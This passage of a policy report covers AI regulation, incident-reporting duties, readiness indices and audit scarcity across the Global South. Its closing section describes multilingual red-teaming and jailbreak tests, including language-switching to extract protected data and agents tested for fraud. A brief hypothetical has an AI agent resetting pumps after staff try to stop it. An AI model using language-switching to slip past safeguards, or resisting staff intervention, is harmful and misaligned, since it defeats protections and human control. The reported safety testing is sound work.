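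The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI is the only binding treaty on the subject. It covers AI systems in general, so the eight jurisdictions in the sample that negotiated or signed it took on no duty specific to general-purpose models.

### South Korea's Framework Act

South Korea's AI law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The law sets transparency duties for generative AI, safety duties for "high-performance" AI, and further requirements for "high-impact" AI, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*.

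The law classifies AI as high-impact based on how it is used. CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas, including drinking water, nuclear plants, medical devices, loan decisions and the assessment of schoolchildren, and the government can add more by decree. The high-performance category depends on the model itself, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations of training computation, the same as California's and ten times the EU's.

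Schwab and colleagues explain that Korea's enforcement decree sets two conditions besides the computation threshold, one on whether the model is state of the art and one on how severe its risks are. A model must meet all three. In the EU, passing the lower computation threshold creates a presumption that the developer must rebut. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's heavier duties and none of Korea's. These are the only two jurisdictions in the sample that base any duty on a measurable property of the model. Fifteen of the seventeen that define general-purpose AI or some type of it rely on a written description, the kind of content the model produces, or both.

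The law's heavier duties applied to very little at first. According to Asia Business Daily, in September 2025 the government knew of no model, Korean or foreign, that met the computation threshold, though it expected some to do so soon. Models have very probably crossed it since. Asia News Network reported that officials also thought no domestic service yet counted as high-impact.

For a country worried about foreign companies, the most useful part of the law may be the clause on representatives. The Act applies to conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users, as Mondaq's *A Closer Look at Korea's Foundational AI Act* explains, and a large foreign company without a Korean office must name someone in the country to deal with the government. The US International Trade Administration lists the tests. A company may need a representative if any one of these is true:

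- Its total revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about $662 million).
- Its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about $6.6 million).
- It had at least one million daily users in Korea on average over the last three months of the year.

A company can also have to appoint a representative if it is fined for ignoring an order from the science ministry. In the case of the father and the malaria medicine, a representative would have given the consumer agency somebody to summon, but would not have made the company obey. The maximum fine in Korea is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, according to FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?*, a software vendor's guide. For a company that only just meets the first test, that is 0.003 percent of a year's revenue. The ministry is also giving guidance instead of fines until January 2027, according to TIMEWELL,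 a Japanese company that advises exporters on the law, and Asia News Network reported that officials might extend the grace period. Korea still has more bargaining power than Kenya because it has a rich market that AI companies want to keep.

### Does Korea make developers test their models?

Schwab and colleagues contradict themselves on whether any jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on model developers. They write in their abstract that none does, but in their section on evaluation they count two binding provisions that reach the company that built the model, the EU's Article 55 and Article 30 of Korea's Framework Act.

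The abstract is probably right about Article 30. In the official English version from Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT (2026), the article's title is "Support for verification and certification of AI safety and trustworthiness", which describes help from the state. The titles of the next two articles begin with "Obligation". If Article 30 does not belong in the count, the EU's Article 55 is the only one of the 136 provisions on testing that requires a developer to test.

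But Korea does impose duties on developers, although a reader of the abstract could conclude otherwise. Article 32, "Obligation to ensure AI safety", is the article that covers high-performance models, as Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* explains. Schwab and colleagues themselves treat Korea's duties to assess and manage risk as binding, in force and applicable to developers.

Korean law already obliges developers of the largest models to manage their risks, but how much testing Article 32 requires depends on a ministry notice that was still under negotiation in August 2026, seven months after the law took effect. Officials need the details in that notice to tell whether a company has complied. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes the September 2025 draft, which would require companies to identify, assess and reduce risks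 throughout a model's life and submit the results to the ministry, first within three months and then every year. A company could hardly do this without testing the model, but the draft mentions red-teaming only in its non-binding guidelines. In August 2026 the software industry association BSA asked the ministry to hold the notice back until work on revising the Act was complete (*「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안에 관한 의견서*, 2026).

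### Four bills and a withdrawn policy

Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have each drafted a general AI law that would put duties on developers. None of the four drafts had passed by 30 July 2026.

Brazil's bill, the oldest, has been before the legislature since May 2023. It would require developers to assess risks and report serious incidents, but it leaves the reporting deadline to authorities, who have not yet set one.

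Chile's government introduced its AI bill in 2024. Two Chilean experts told Schwab and colleagues that they expected it to go no further in its current form. One noted that academics, companies and civil society groups had opposed the government's revised text, which closely followed the EU's AI Act. The administration that took office in March 2026 has not supported the bill either.

Kenya's bill, which reached the Senate in February 2026, would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner with enforcement powers and require developers to assess their models' risks before release. Both this bill and Nigeria's November 2025 bill would have a regulator accredit AI auditors, an idea that Schwab and colleagues trace to financial and standards regulation. Nigeria's bill would also require the minister to publish a yearly report on compliance, but it contains no prohibitions and no duty to report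 incidents.

These four bills are among the most demanding texts in the sample, while countries with larger AI industries mostly prefer voluntary rules. Schwab and colleagues leave open whether having an AI industry makes a government less ambitious, and four bills are too few to tell. Drafting a strict law also costs much less than staffing the office that enforces it, and none of the four governments has had to pay for that staff yet.

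South Africa has no bill, and the researchers found nothing there that met their test in any of the four areas. The government had published a draft national AI policy, but the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew it in April 2026 after internal checks confirmed that its reference list contained fictitious sources, according to ITWeb's *UCT research warns SA cannot delay AI regulation* (2026). The country was still working on a policy in September. ITWeb also describes a doctoral thesis at the University of Cape Town by Nokuthula Olorunju, who wants a binding framework in South Africa but advises countries to start with rules they can realistically carry out. Olorunju also warns that overlapping laws leave it unclear which institution is responsible for what, which is how the father's complaint got stuck between two agencies.

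Some countries outside the sample have legislated faster. Kazakhstan's president signed an AI law in November 2025 and Vietnam's National Assembly passed one that December, and both took effect in early 2026. The mapping omits both laws, as well as Ethiopia's bill, so any finding that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires something applies only to the twenty it examined.

### One incident in Nairobi

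Serious incident reporting is the area with the least law, with only 27 provisions. Eight jurisdictions have none, and France and Germany have only those that come from the EU. Nine of the 27 concern the model's provider, roughly its developer, and three of those nine are binding and in force. All three are EU law, so no provider in the sample has a binding duty to report serious incidents to anyone outside the EU.

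Schwab and colleagues break a reporting duty into four elements: who receives the report, what triggers the duty, when the report is due, and the consequence for failing to send it.

Suppose a private hospital in Nairobi connects an American company's model to the software that sets its infusion pumps. The model reads micrograms as milligrams, and four patients on one ward die before a nurse notices. The company trained the model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earns well over $500 million a year. It also sells the model in Europe, California and South Korea.

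Under the EU's AI Act, the company would probably have to report the four deaths to the AI Office, as in the case of the girl's malaria medicine. The Act requires a report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A regulator can still decide that three months was an undue delay, although the company would have more room to argue than it would with a fixed deadline. Schwab and colleagues consider the duty incomplete because it has no fixed deadline, but they go too far in arguing that a company therefore cannot breach it. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also accept a staged timetable, which allows ten days for a death.

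California's law specifies who must receive a report and how soon, but these four deaths would not trigger one because they are far below its threshold for catastrophic risk. California also requires a report when a developer loses control of a frontier model and even one person dies or is injured. That rule would apply if the model had been working as an agent and had kept resetting the pumps after staff tried to stop it.

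South Korea has one reporting rule, in guidelines from its financial supervisor. They ask financial companies to report at once if an AI incident threatens to spread through the financial system, but compliance is voluntary and the guidelines don't cover hospitals. According to Baker Botts, the draft notice under Article 32 would go further and require developers of the largest models to report serious incidents to the science ministry within seven days. Deaths in Kenya might not count, since the Act covers conduct abroad only where it affects the Korean market or Korean users. The company could argue that the deaths had no such effect, even if hospitals in Seoul were running the same model with the same fault. Failing to report would probably not lead directly to a fine, because by TIMEWELL's account only three kinds of breach do. For most others, the ministry must first issue an order and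 can fine the company only if it doesn't comply.

In Kenya itself, no rule in the mapping would require anyone to report the deaths. The country's 2025 AI strategy promises a reporting channel, but the government has not yet set it up. In their records, Schwab and colleagues list this promise as Kenya's only provision on reporting, and they list none for Chile or Nigeria. This contradicts their statement elsewhere that the bills in Kenya, Brazil, Chile and Nigeria would impose reporting duties on developers. Of the four, only Brazil's bill appears to contain such a duty. Kenya's bill would, however, create a commissioner who could receive the reports if a later rule required them.

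| Rules | Addressee | Trigger | Period | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | AI Office | Met by a death | "Without undue delay" | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million |
| California SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Not met by a dosing error with four deaths | 15 days | Penalty of up to $1 million |
| South Korea, draft notice | Ministry of Science and ICT | Doubtful for deaths abroad | 7 days | Probably an order first, then up to about $20,000 |
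| Kenya, strategy and draft bill | Channel promised in the strategy | None | None | None |

Older laws would not necessarily fill the gap. Several governments route reports of AI incidents through channels they built for other events, such as cyberattacks, breaches of personal data or money laundering. These channels already work, but each is still triggered only by the kind of event it was built for. In the Nairobi case no data leaked, no service went down and no money moved, so nothing would have triggered a report through them. Israel has dealt with this problem by rewriting one channel's trigger. Its money-laundering authority tells banks and others to file a report when the use of generative AI or deepfakes raises a suspicion.

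Only three provisions in the sample state both a numerical deadline and a penalty. Two are EU rules on AI systems. The third is the Brazilian judiciary's resolution, which requires reports within 72 hours when generative AI causes harm in the courts. Schwab and colleagues count it as binding in their analysis but list it as soft law in their references. Penalties are sometimes left out on purpose. India's AI guidelines keep them out of a planned national incident database, and a committee of India's central bank recommended a tolerant approach to banks that report in good faith. Companies may well report more if they don't fear being penalized, but a company with something to hide can ignore the request.

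Even a complete set of duties would miss some harms. If models from three different companies confused units in the same way, and hospitals in Kampala, Lusaka and Accra each lost one patient as a result, each company would know of one death and have no reason to see a pattern. No law in the sample gives anyone the job of combining such reports.

Kenya could start recording serious AI incidents without waiting for its bill. Schwab and colleagues take up Iradukunda's proposal that countries keep their own databases of such incidents, sorted into the categories used in the EU's code of practice, and share them with the EU's AI Office. The office could then use Kenya's evidence to demand documents from a developer or restrict its model. Kenya would benefit from powers it doesn't have, but it would depend on EU officials to take an interest in its evidence, and Iradukunda expects the better-resourced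 partner in such an arrangement to set the agenda.

### Rules that work without being AI law

Counting binding provisions can understate how active a country is. Japan has none, but its 2026 guideline on how government bodies buy generative AI includes checks before release and again after a major update. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey", because those that want government contracts cannot ignore it. In the UAE, a bank that disregards the central bank's guidance on AI risks losing its licence. Chile's consumer agency recommended that chatbots identify themselves as AI. Companies resisted at first, but chatbots on Chilean shopping sites now do so.

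The researchers learned of these cases from experts, since the documents alone do not show whether anyone follows them. They had such evidence for only a few jurisdictions. The dataset could also overstate the strength of some binding rules, because a rule that nobody enforces looks as strong in it as one that companies fear.

Guidance is most effective when it comes from financial supervisors. Five documents on AI in finance contain 21 of the provisions, and 15 of those come from a body with the power to act if a firm ignores them. The supervisor already licenses the firms and talks to them regularly, so it can set expectations about AI without waiting for parliament. Finance is therefore a sensible starting point for a country with few staff. But a banking supervisor has authority only over what banks do with a model. The four sector-specific provisions that address the developer's own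 model, three from Singapore and one from the UK, are all unenforceable.

Schwab and colleagues also left court rulings and most general technology rules out of their mapping, because they wanted to see what governments had written specifically for general-purpose AI. The families in Nairobi might still sue the hospital for negligence, and a data protection authority can act against a chatbot that misuses personal data, even if the law never mentions AI. Indonesia and Malaysia relied on their general powers over online content when they blocked the chatbot Grok in January 2026.

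## Scores and counts of countries' capacity to oversee AI

A government can pass a law and still lack the information, technical staff and leverage to oversee a model. Several organisations publish scores comparing countries' readiness for AI. Most measure how well a country can use AI, not whether it can make a foreign developer answer its questions.

### What goes into a readiness score

Index makers first choose facts they can check for every country, such as whether it has a national AI strategy. They turn each fact into a number on a common scale, group the numbers under headings, give each heading a weight, and add everything up. Changing the weights alone can change how countries rank.

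The Government AI Readiness Index 2025, which Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) produced for the consultancy Oxford Insights, gives Rwanda 78.75 out of 100 for governance and 33.92 for AI infrastructure. New Zealand gets 71.88 and 57.24. On these two scores alone, New Zealand would lead by 64.6 to 56.3 if they had equal weight, but Rwanda would lead by 69.8 to 69.0 if governance counted for 80 percent. An investor choosing a site for a data centre would give infrastructure a lot of weight, while somebody who wants to know which government could regulate a chatbot might give it very little.

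### The World Internet Conference assessment

Qiao and colleagues' November 2026 report for the World Internet Conference comes closest to measuring oversight of frontier models. It assesses how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI, and avoids this problem by not combining its scores into an overall score or rank for each country. Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are upper-middle-income, and the other three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are grouped together as lower-middle- and low-income.

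The assessment has six dimensions:

- institutions and organisation
- technical safety, including research and the testing of models
- verification of what companies disclose and whether they comply
- monitoring of risks and response to incidents
- accountability, which covers matters such as who is responsible for open-weight models and AI agents
- international cooperation, training and public participation

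These contain 22 indicators, based on 130 factual yes-or-no questions that the researchers answered. A fixed rule turns the answers for each indicator into one of five tiers: S (the best), A, B, C or D. The report describes a country in tier S or A as having "relatively stable arrangements".

| Indicator | Share of the 24 countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
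| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Laws, policies and ethical rules | More than half |
| Safety research and risk modelling | Nearly half |
| Independent verification | More than 40 percent |
| Red-teaming and safety auditing | Fewer than 40 percent |
| Sharing risk information across borders | Fewer than 30 percent |
| Dividing responsibility between developers, deployers and others | About a quarter |
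| Reporting incidents | About a quarter |
| Controlling deployment | About a fifth |

The countries scored highest on institutions and organisation, and lower on technical safety, verification and accountability. Most of the countries take part in international bodies, but few routinely exchange information about risks or hold joint exercises.

Part of the gap between the top and the bottom of the table comes from the tier rules. A country can reach tier A for standards by publishing an AI standard, even an exact copy of an international one, and participating in the international committee on AI standards. It can reach tier A for controlling deployment only if its authorities have suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. A country with all the powers it needs could therefore miss tier A because it had no occasion to use them.

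The rule for laws is also easy to satisfy. A pending bill and one investigation of an AI product are enough for tier A. More than half the countries can therefore do well on this indicator, even though Schwab and colleagues found binding rules for model developers only in the EU and South Korea within their sample. The fifth of countries that can control deployment amounts to about five of the 24. Since the 24 include the United States, China and three EU members, the share may be lower in the rest of the world.

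Many of the 130 facts concern a country's own companies and researchers. For example, a domestic developer's published red-teaming results count towards the country's tier for testing, and its transparency report towards the tier for disclosure. A country without AI developers has fewer ways to earn these points, however well its regulator deals with foreign ones. A few facts concern foreign companies, such as whether a court or regulator has ruled on a foreign provider. The researchers recorded whether a country has a dedicated budget for AI governance but not how large it is, so a country with two officials could get the same answer as one with two hundred.

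### Five judgements out of twelve

High-income countries were much better prepared overall than the upper-middle-income group and the group of three poorer countries, which were at a similar level. The three poorer countries were especially weak in technical safety and accountability.

Egypt (52nd), Ethiopia (91st) and India (27th) all rank in the upper half of the 195 countries in the Oxford Insights index. Qiao and colleagues chose countries partly for how much public information they offered, which tends to leave out states with few published documents, and they do not extend their findings beyond the sample. Their findings are therefore not enough to conclude that poor countries have caught up with middle-income ones.

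The percentages for this group also rest on very few judgements. The dimension on institutions has four indicators, so three countries give twelve judgements. The group's largest share in any one tier of that dimension is 42 percent, or five of the twelve. If one more document from Addis Ababa moved a judgement into that tier, the share would rise to 50 percent. The dimensions with three indicators have only nine judgements, each worth 11 percentage points. The high-income group has 52 judgements on institutions, so changing one shifts its result by only about two points.

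The researchers relied on public sources, mainly laws, gazettes and official websites, and recorded the position as of 31 August 2026. A "no" means they found no evidence in the sources they had listed, so a ministry that tests chatbots but never publishes the results would get a "no". They did not count general data protection or cybersecurity laws, although regulators can use them against AI companies.

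Qiao Qian of Renmin University of China, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge led the project. Everyone in the writing group worked for a Chinese university or institute or for the conference. The wider list of members and contributors includes staff of Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which develop AI models, as well as people from the British Standards Institution and the UNESCO office for East Asia. Some of these people therefore had an interest in how China and its companies were rated. The project published the rule for every tier, so outsiders can check its judgements, and it did not rank countries, which removes the most obvious way to favour one.

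### Two larger indices

The Oxford Insights index covers 195 countries with 69 indicators. Earlier editions measured how ready a government was to use AI in public services. The 2025 edition, the latest on Oxford Insights' website as of late October 2026, measures how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. Because the index now measures something different, changes in rank since the previous edition, such as China's rise from 23rd to 8th, are hard to interpret.

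The index's governance score mostly reflects whether a government promotes clear principles and supports people in following them. Nigeria scores 78.13, almost the same as Singapore's 78.30 and above Canada's 76.85. South Africa scores 76.58. Yet Schwab and colleagues found no binding rule on general-purpose AI in Nigeria and nothing that met their test in South Africa.

Sub-Saharan Africa has the lowest average score of the index's nine regions, at 29.12 out of 100. South Sudan, which ranks 194th, scores zero for policy capacity and 4.63 for governance. Iida and colleagues report that 29 countries in the region have an AI strategy or are writing one. They found that 13 countries commit in their strategies to monitoring risks, but only four explain in detail how they would assess those risks.

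Small differences in rank on the Government AI Readiness Index may mean little. Cruz (2025), in *Philippines improves seven spots in Government AI Readiness Index*, reported that the country had climbed seven places to 49th. Oxford Insights then found that it had published incorrect scores, and its corrected version in January 2026 ranked the Philippines 43rd, a change of six places.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) scores 174 economies in its AI Preparedness Index, which covers digital infrastructure, skills and labour policies, innovation and economic integration, and regulation and ethics. Advanced economies average 0.68, emerging markets 0.46 and low-income countries 0.32, according to *AI Preparedness Index Shows Global South Is Not Ready for Artificial Intelligence* (Vota, 2026). *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cautions that the index measures readiness to adopt AI. The scores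 downloaded for that paper in October 2026 still referred to 2023, before the EU had adopted its AI Act.

A World Bank analysis of countries that do unusually well on the IMF index found that the high-income ones had the most balanced scores across areas. Poorer countries may therefore reach a respectable total by doing well in only one or two areas, which may not include regulation.

The two indices often disagree. The IMF ranks below come from NDTV's *International Monetary Fund maps 174 countries artificial intelligence readiness*.

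| Country | Oxford Insights index, rank of 195 | IMF index, rank of 174 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 8 | 31 |
| India | 27 | 72 |
| Bangladesh | 75 | 113 |
| Sri Lanka | 80 | 92 |

India's 45-place gap probably has two causes. Oxford Insights gives India 96 out of 100 for policy capacity, which covers a clear national plan, the resources to carry it out and international cooperation, while the IMF looks at conditions across the whole economy, which are harder to improve by publishing a plan. The Oxford Insights index is also two years newer, and governments did a lot of AI planning in that time.

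Disagreement is common among such indices. *From Maturity Models to Ground Truth* (Albayaydh and Flechais, 2026) cites a comparison of seven AI-readiness indices that found an average correlation of only 33 to 47 percent. Indices that rose and fell together perfectly would have a correlation of 100 percent, and unrelated ones would be near zero. The comparison's explanation for part of the disagreement is that national scores hide gaps between cities and villages, men and women, and rich and poor. But nearly every national score hides such gaps, so differences in what the indices measure, and when, seem a better explanation.

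### Scores for institutions, not for people's experience

Albayaydh and Flechais, researchers at the University of Oxford, make a more basic objection. They examine maturity models, which rate a country's institutions by stage of development. Their main example is the Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations, which assessors have used more than 120 times in over 85 countries. Assessors hold workshops with officials, regulators, companies and civil society groups, then rate the country in five areas on a five-stage scale from "start-up" to "dynamic".

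The people in those workshops can say whether a data protection authority exists, but they are less likely to know whether a domestic worker in Amman has heard of it. Albayaydh and Flechais describe such a worker, who lives in a house where a smart camera streams to a phone she has never seen. Jordan has a data protection law and a cybersecurity strategy, but she knows of no office where she could complain. Albayaydh and Flechais call this distance between institutions and households the "last-mile governance gap".

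People may not understand the rules or know about them. The person who controls a device often has power over others in the home. Complaint procedures may be out of reach, and some people cannot afford a reliable connection. A maturity score can miss these problems because it is based on what institutions do and doesn't measure whom they reach. For example, a national awareness campaign can raise the score even if most people never saw the campaign or could not read its language.

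The two researchers collected no new data. They combined their experience conducting these assessments with earlier fieldwork in Jordan, then compared the results with studies from Kenya and China and with fifteen published country assessments. Their cases concern home cameras and voice assistants, not frontier models, and the paper does not estimate how many households the gap affects.

Their reasoning still applies to the father who asked a chatbot about malaria medicine. Under the World Internet Conference's rules, his country would get a "yes" for having a complaints channel that covers AI, even if no parent knew about it. Qiao and colleagues partly avoid this problem by requiring records of actual enforcement for some facts. But readers can't tell from one recorded decision how many other complaints got no result. Albayaydh and Flechais want assessors to try four cheap additional indicators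 about households within the existing maturity model.

### Differences within the Global South

Governments across the Global South also differ in what they want from AI governance, which a single readiness scale cannot capture. *The Differentiated Global South* (2026), by Cai and Guan of Fudan University in Shanghai, sorts these countries by capability and by priorities. Capability covers infrastructure, research, capital and industry, skills, and regulatory institutions. Cai and Guan judge priorities from national strategies, draft laws, budgets and patterns of international cooperation.

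| Type | What governments put first | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Development-first | Using AI for development goals | Most African Union members |
| Rule-balancing | Safety and compliance, drawing on outside rules | ASEAN |
| Sovereignty-shaping | Control over their own technology and rules | India, Brazil, the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia |
| External-embedding | Working through regional and international bodies | Pacific island states, Caribbean nations |

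Cai and Guan treat capability as the main cause of these differences because it limits what a government can choose. Africa, for example, has about 260 data centres, against more than 4,400 in the United States. A country with large markets, its own engineers and a seat in important negotiations can try to write rules, while a small island state will more often adapt a template from UNESCO or a regional organisation.

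The typology shows that not all these countries simply take rules from Washington, Brussels or Beijing, but its groups are very broad. ASEAN includes Singapore, which ranks 7th in the Oxford Insights index, and Myanmar, which ranks 173rd. A country's type is also a poor guide to its law. Brazil and India are both "sovereignty-shaping", but Schwab and colleagues found eighteen binding provisions in Brazil and one in India.

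Cai and Guan doubt that the Global South will soon act as a single bloc. They expect looser cooperation on affordable computing power, open models, data in local languages and AI for public services. Those projects could make countries less dependent on foreign companies, but would not by themselves give any regulator access to a frontier model. Cai and Guan say that real inclusion would enable countries to evaluate models and regulate what their governments buy, and acknowledge that signing an international declaration is not enough.

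### Fewer than twenty published audits

Counting finished audits shows more directly whether anyone checks AI systems. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments over the past decade in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia, or roughly ten to fifteen by its strictest definition. Researchers have documented 234 public-sector algorithms in Latin America alone.

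The two authors counted as an audit any structured, independent check that examined the training data, behaviour or effects of a system in use or nearly so, and that produced documented findings. They included audits that clients commissioned from outsiders and audits that outsiders started themselves. They excluded journalism, advocacy, policy reviews and national readiness scores.

| Region | Published audits named | What the auditors examined |
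|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 3 | A hospital warning system in Brazil; a predictor of teenage pregnancy and a face recognition system for finding fugitives, both in Argentina |
| India | 3 | Commercial face and speech recognition |
| Rest of South Asia, Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa and the Caribbean | 0 | |

These six fall short of both ten and twenty, so the higher figures must include looser kinds of work or unpublished audits. They may count Amnesty International's attempt to audit a welfare system in the Indian state of Telangana, which became a study of methods and human rights because the organisation could not get access to the system. GobLab, a Chilean university group, has also published summaries of more than a dozen assessments, and counting each one separately would take the total past twenty.

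Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't explain how they searched, so they may have missed reports in some languages. A few missing reports would not change the main finding much, because even forty audits in ten years would be very few for regions where most of the world's people live.

One of the unpublished audits reports how well a government's model performed, which a readiness score cannot show. A Latin American government used the model to predict which children would enter a protection programme that separated them from their families. The model had a ranking accuracy of 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. But only about 3 children in 1,000 were ever separated. Officials used a threshold that flagged the 5 percent of children with the highest scores, and this detected 73 percent of the children who were later separated. Among 10,000 children, it would flag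 500 and find about 22 of the 30 who were later separated. The other 478 would be false alarms, and eight children would be missed. The institutions that commissioned the audit received the report in March 2020 and never released it.

Most systems in the count were narrow tools like this one, not frontier models. Thirteen lighter assessments in Africa, Asia and the Pacific, which the paper does not count as audits, came closest to checking general-purpose AI. Some of them examined chatbots built on large language models. One such chatbot gave farming advice in Kenya and India. Its makers had tested its answers carefully, but they had no structured defence against instructions designed to manipulate it and no plan for AI incidents. Such assessments examine what a deployer has built, and the model's developer may play no part in them.

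The count therefore gives little direct evidence about who tests frontier models, but it suggests that a regulator in Accra or Dhaka trying to hire an experienced auditor would find few people nearby who had published an audit of any AI system.

Galdon Clavell and Magaard contrast their count with a 2024 British government study, which found 524 firms selling AI assurance (testing, auditing and related services) in the United Kingdom, only 84 of which specialised in it. The contrast gives some idea of where the industry is, but it compares firms in one place with published audits in others, and a British firm may produce dozens of confidential reports or none. Published audits can be scarce in rich places too. New York City requires audits of hiring algorithms, yet fewer than 5 percent of the employers covered by the law had published one.

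The authors also have a financial interest in the subject. They wrote the paper for the Eticas Foundation, the non-profit arm of Eticas, whose commercial arm sells audits. Eticas carried out much of the work the paper describes, including the child-welfare audit and the thirteen assessments. The authors blame the shortage of audits on a lack of funding, not skill. They want donors to pay for independent evaluation of every AI system the donors support, which would bring Eticas more business. The authors disclose the commercial arm. Anyone who thinks their count is too low can challenge it by naming published audits they missed.

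## How unevenly the risks fall: tests across languages and incident records

Auditors often need permission to examine a system, but anyone with an account, or with the hardware to run an open-weight model, can ask a model the same questions in English and in Swahili and compare the replies. Researchers have done this since at least 2023, and AI safety institutes from several countries have done it together. Their results show how well safeguards work outside English, but counting the people AI has harmed would take records of real incidents.

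### How a multilingual safety test works

Testers begin with a list of prompts, usually in English. Many of the prompts ask for something a model should refuse, such as help with a crime, and some lists add harmless requests to catch models that refuse too much. Translators put the list into each language being tested. The testers send every version to the model, and graders decide whether each answer is a refusal and whether it is harmful. The graders can be people who speak the language or another AI model, which is much cheaper.

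A model may give few harmful answers in a language because it handles that language poorly, not because it is safe. Suppose a model receives 100 dangerous requests in English. It refuses 80, answers 10 harmlessly and gives harmful help with 10. Given the same requests in Yoruba, it refuses 2, gives harmful help with 10 and replies to the other 88 with gibberish. The rate of harmful answers is 10 percent in both languages, but the model refuses almost nothing in Yoruba, so many of the 88 gibberish replies could become harmful if its Yoruba improved. Some testers therefore also record how often the model understood the request.

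Translation can change a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes an English prompt that asked a model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more innocent word meaning "copy". A model's refusal in English and help in Malay would therefore reveal little about its safeguards.

The choice of prompts also affects failure rates. *TukaBench* (2026), a test in English and seven African languages, uses new prompts that people wrote, rooted in local settings, and excludes any that GPT-5.2 trivially refused. This filtering should raise failure rates, so they are not a good estimate of how often a model fails in general.

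### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

The network brings together AI safety institutes and similar government offices, including one from Kenya. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led its language exercise, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In the months before February 2025, participants tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set of 699 prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and resistance to jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model ignore its safeguards.

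Human graders judged an average of 85.1 percent of one model's answers acceptable and 73.7 percent of the other's. The network did not reveal which model was which. Both models scored within about 10 to 15 percent of their English results in every language.

The gaps between languages were larger for resistance to jailbreaks than in these averages. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers only about half the time. In Japan's own run of this part of the test, attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 percent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 percent in English. Japan is rich and its language has plenty of digital text, so weak safeguards outside English are not only a problem for poor countries. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other.

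The Telugu results show why testers need to check whether a model understood the question. Many answers counted as harmless because they were irrelevant, and one model replied in English to more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts. A single native speaker graded all the Telugu answers.

The network then tested AI agents, as its *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) describes. Two models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. The network had added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. The tasks tested whether an agent would commit fraud or leak sensitive information. Some requests were openly malicious, while others were innocent but would expose private data if the agent followed them carelessly.

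| | Conversation exercise | Agent exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Languages | 10 | 9 |
| Tests in each language | Up to 699 prompts | 156 tasks |
| Better model's average | 85.1% acceptable | About 46% passed |
| Weaker model's average | 73.7% acceptable | About 23% passed |
| Largest disagreement between human and AI graders | 18.9% | 41% |

The agents' scores are low partly because an agent failed if it either carried out a fraud or refused an innocent task, and could also fail for carrying out an innocent task badly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 percent of the innocent tasks. The pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40 percent, than in the other languages, but only with one of the two models. With 156 tasks, a difference of 2 points is about three tasks. The exercise is therefore weak evidence that agents put Telugu speakers at more risk than English speakers,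 and better evidence that these agents were unreliable for everyone.

### Singapore's red-teaming challenge

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, tested whether models repeat stereotypes that people in a particular Asian country would recognise. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes how 54 experts from nine countries questioned four models in November 2024: Claude 3.5, Llama 3.1 70B, Aya 23 8B and Singapore's own SEA-LION. The experts posed as ordinary users, not attackers, and worked in both English and a regional language such as Thai or Hindi.

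Participants flagged 2,209 answers as biased. Graders agreed with them on 927 of 1,380 answers in regional languages (67.2 percent) and 408 of 829 in English (49.2 percent). IMDA says this suggests that safeguards against cultural bias may be weaker outside English, but warns that the participants' language skills influenced the result.

The percentages also call for caution because they are shares of flagged answers, so they measure how often graders agreed with a complaint, not how often the models were biased. The graders differed too. Staff linked to IMDA marked the English answers, and an annotator appointed for each country marked the others. A Thai annotator may well notice an insult to Thai women that someone in Singapore would miss. Still, the challenge shows how easily ordinary questions can produce a biased answer, since 86.1 percent of the upheld cases took only one prompt.

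In the next challenge, more than 80 participants from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) gives the first observations. One participant needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, but succeeded at once on the same app in Khmer, the language of Cambodia. This is a single case, and IMDA doesn't say which attempt came first. If it was the English one, what the participant learned about the app may have helped in Khmer.

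### Has the gap narrowed?

*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023) introduced what its authors believed was the first multilingual jailbreak dataset, with 315 prompts in English and each of nine other languages. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) cites research from 2023 in which jailbreaks using low-resource languages succeeded 79 percent of the time against GPT-4.

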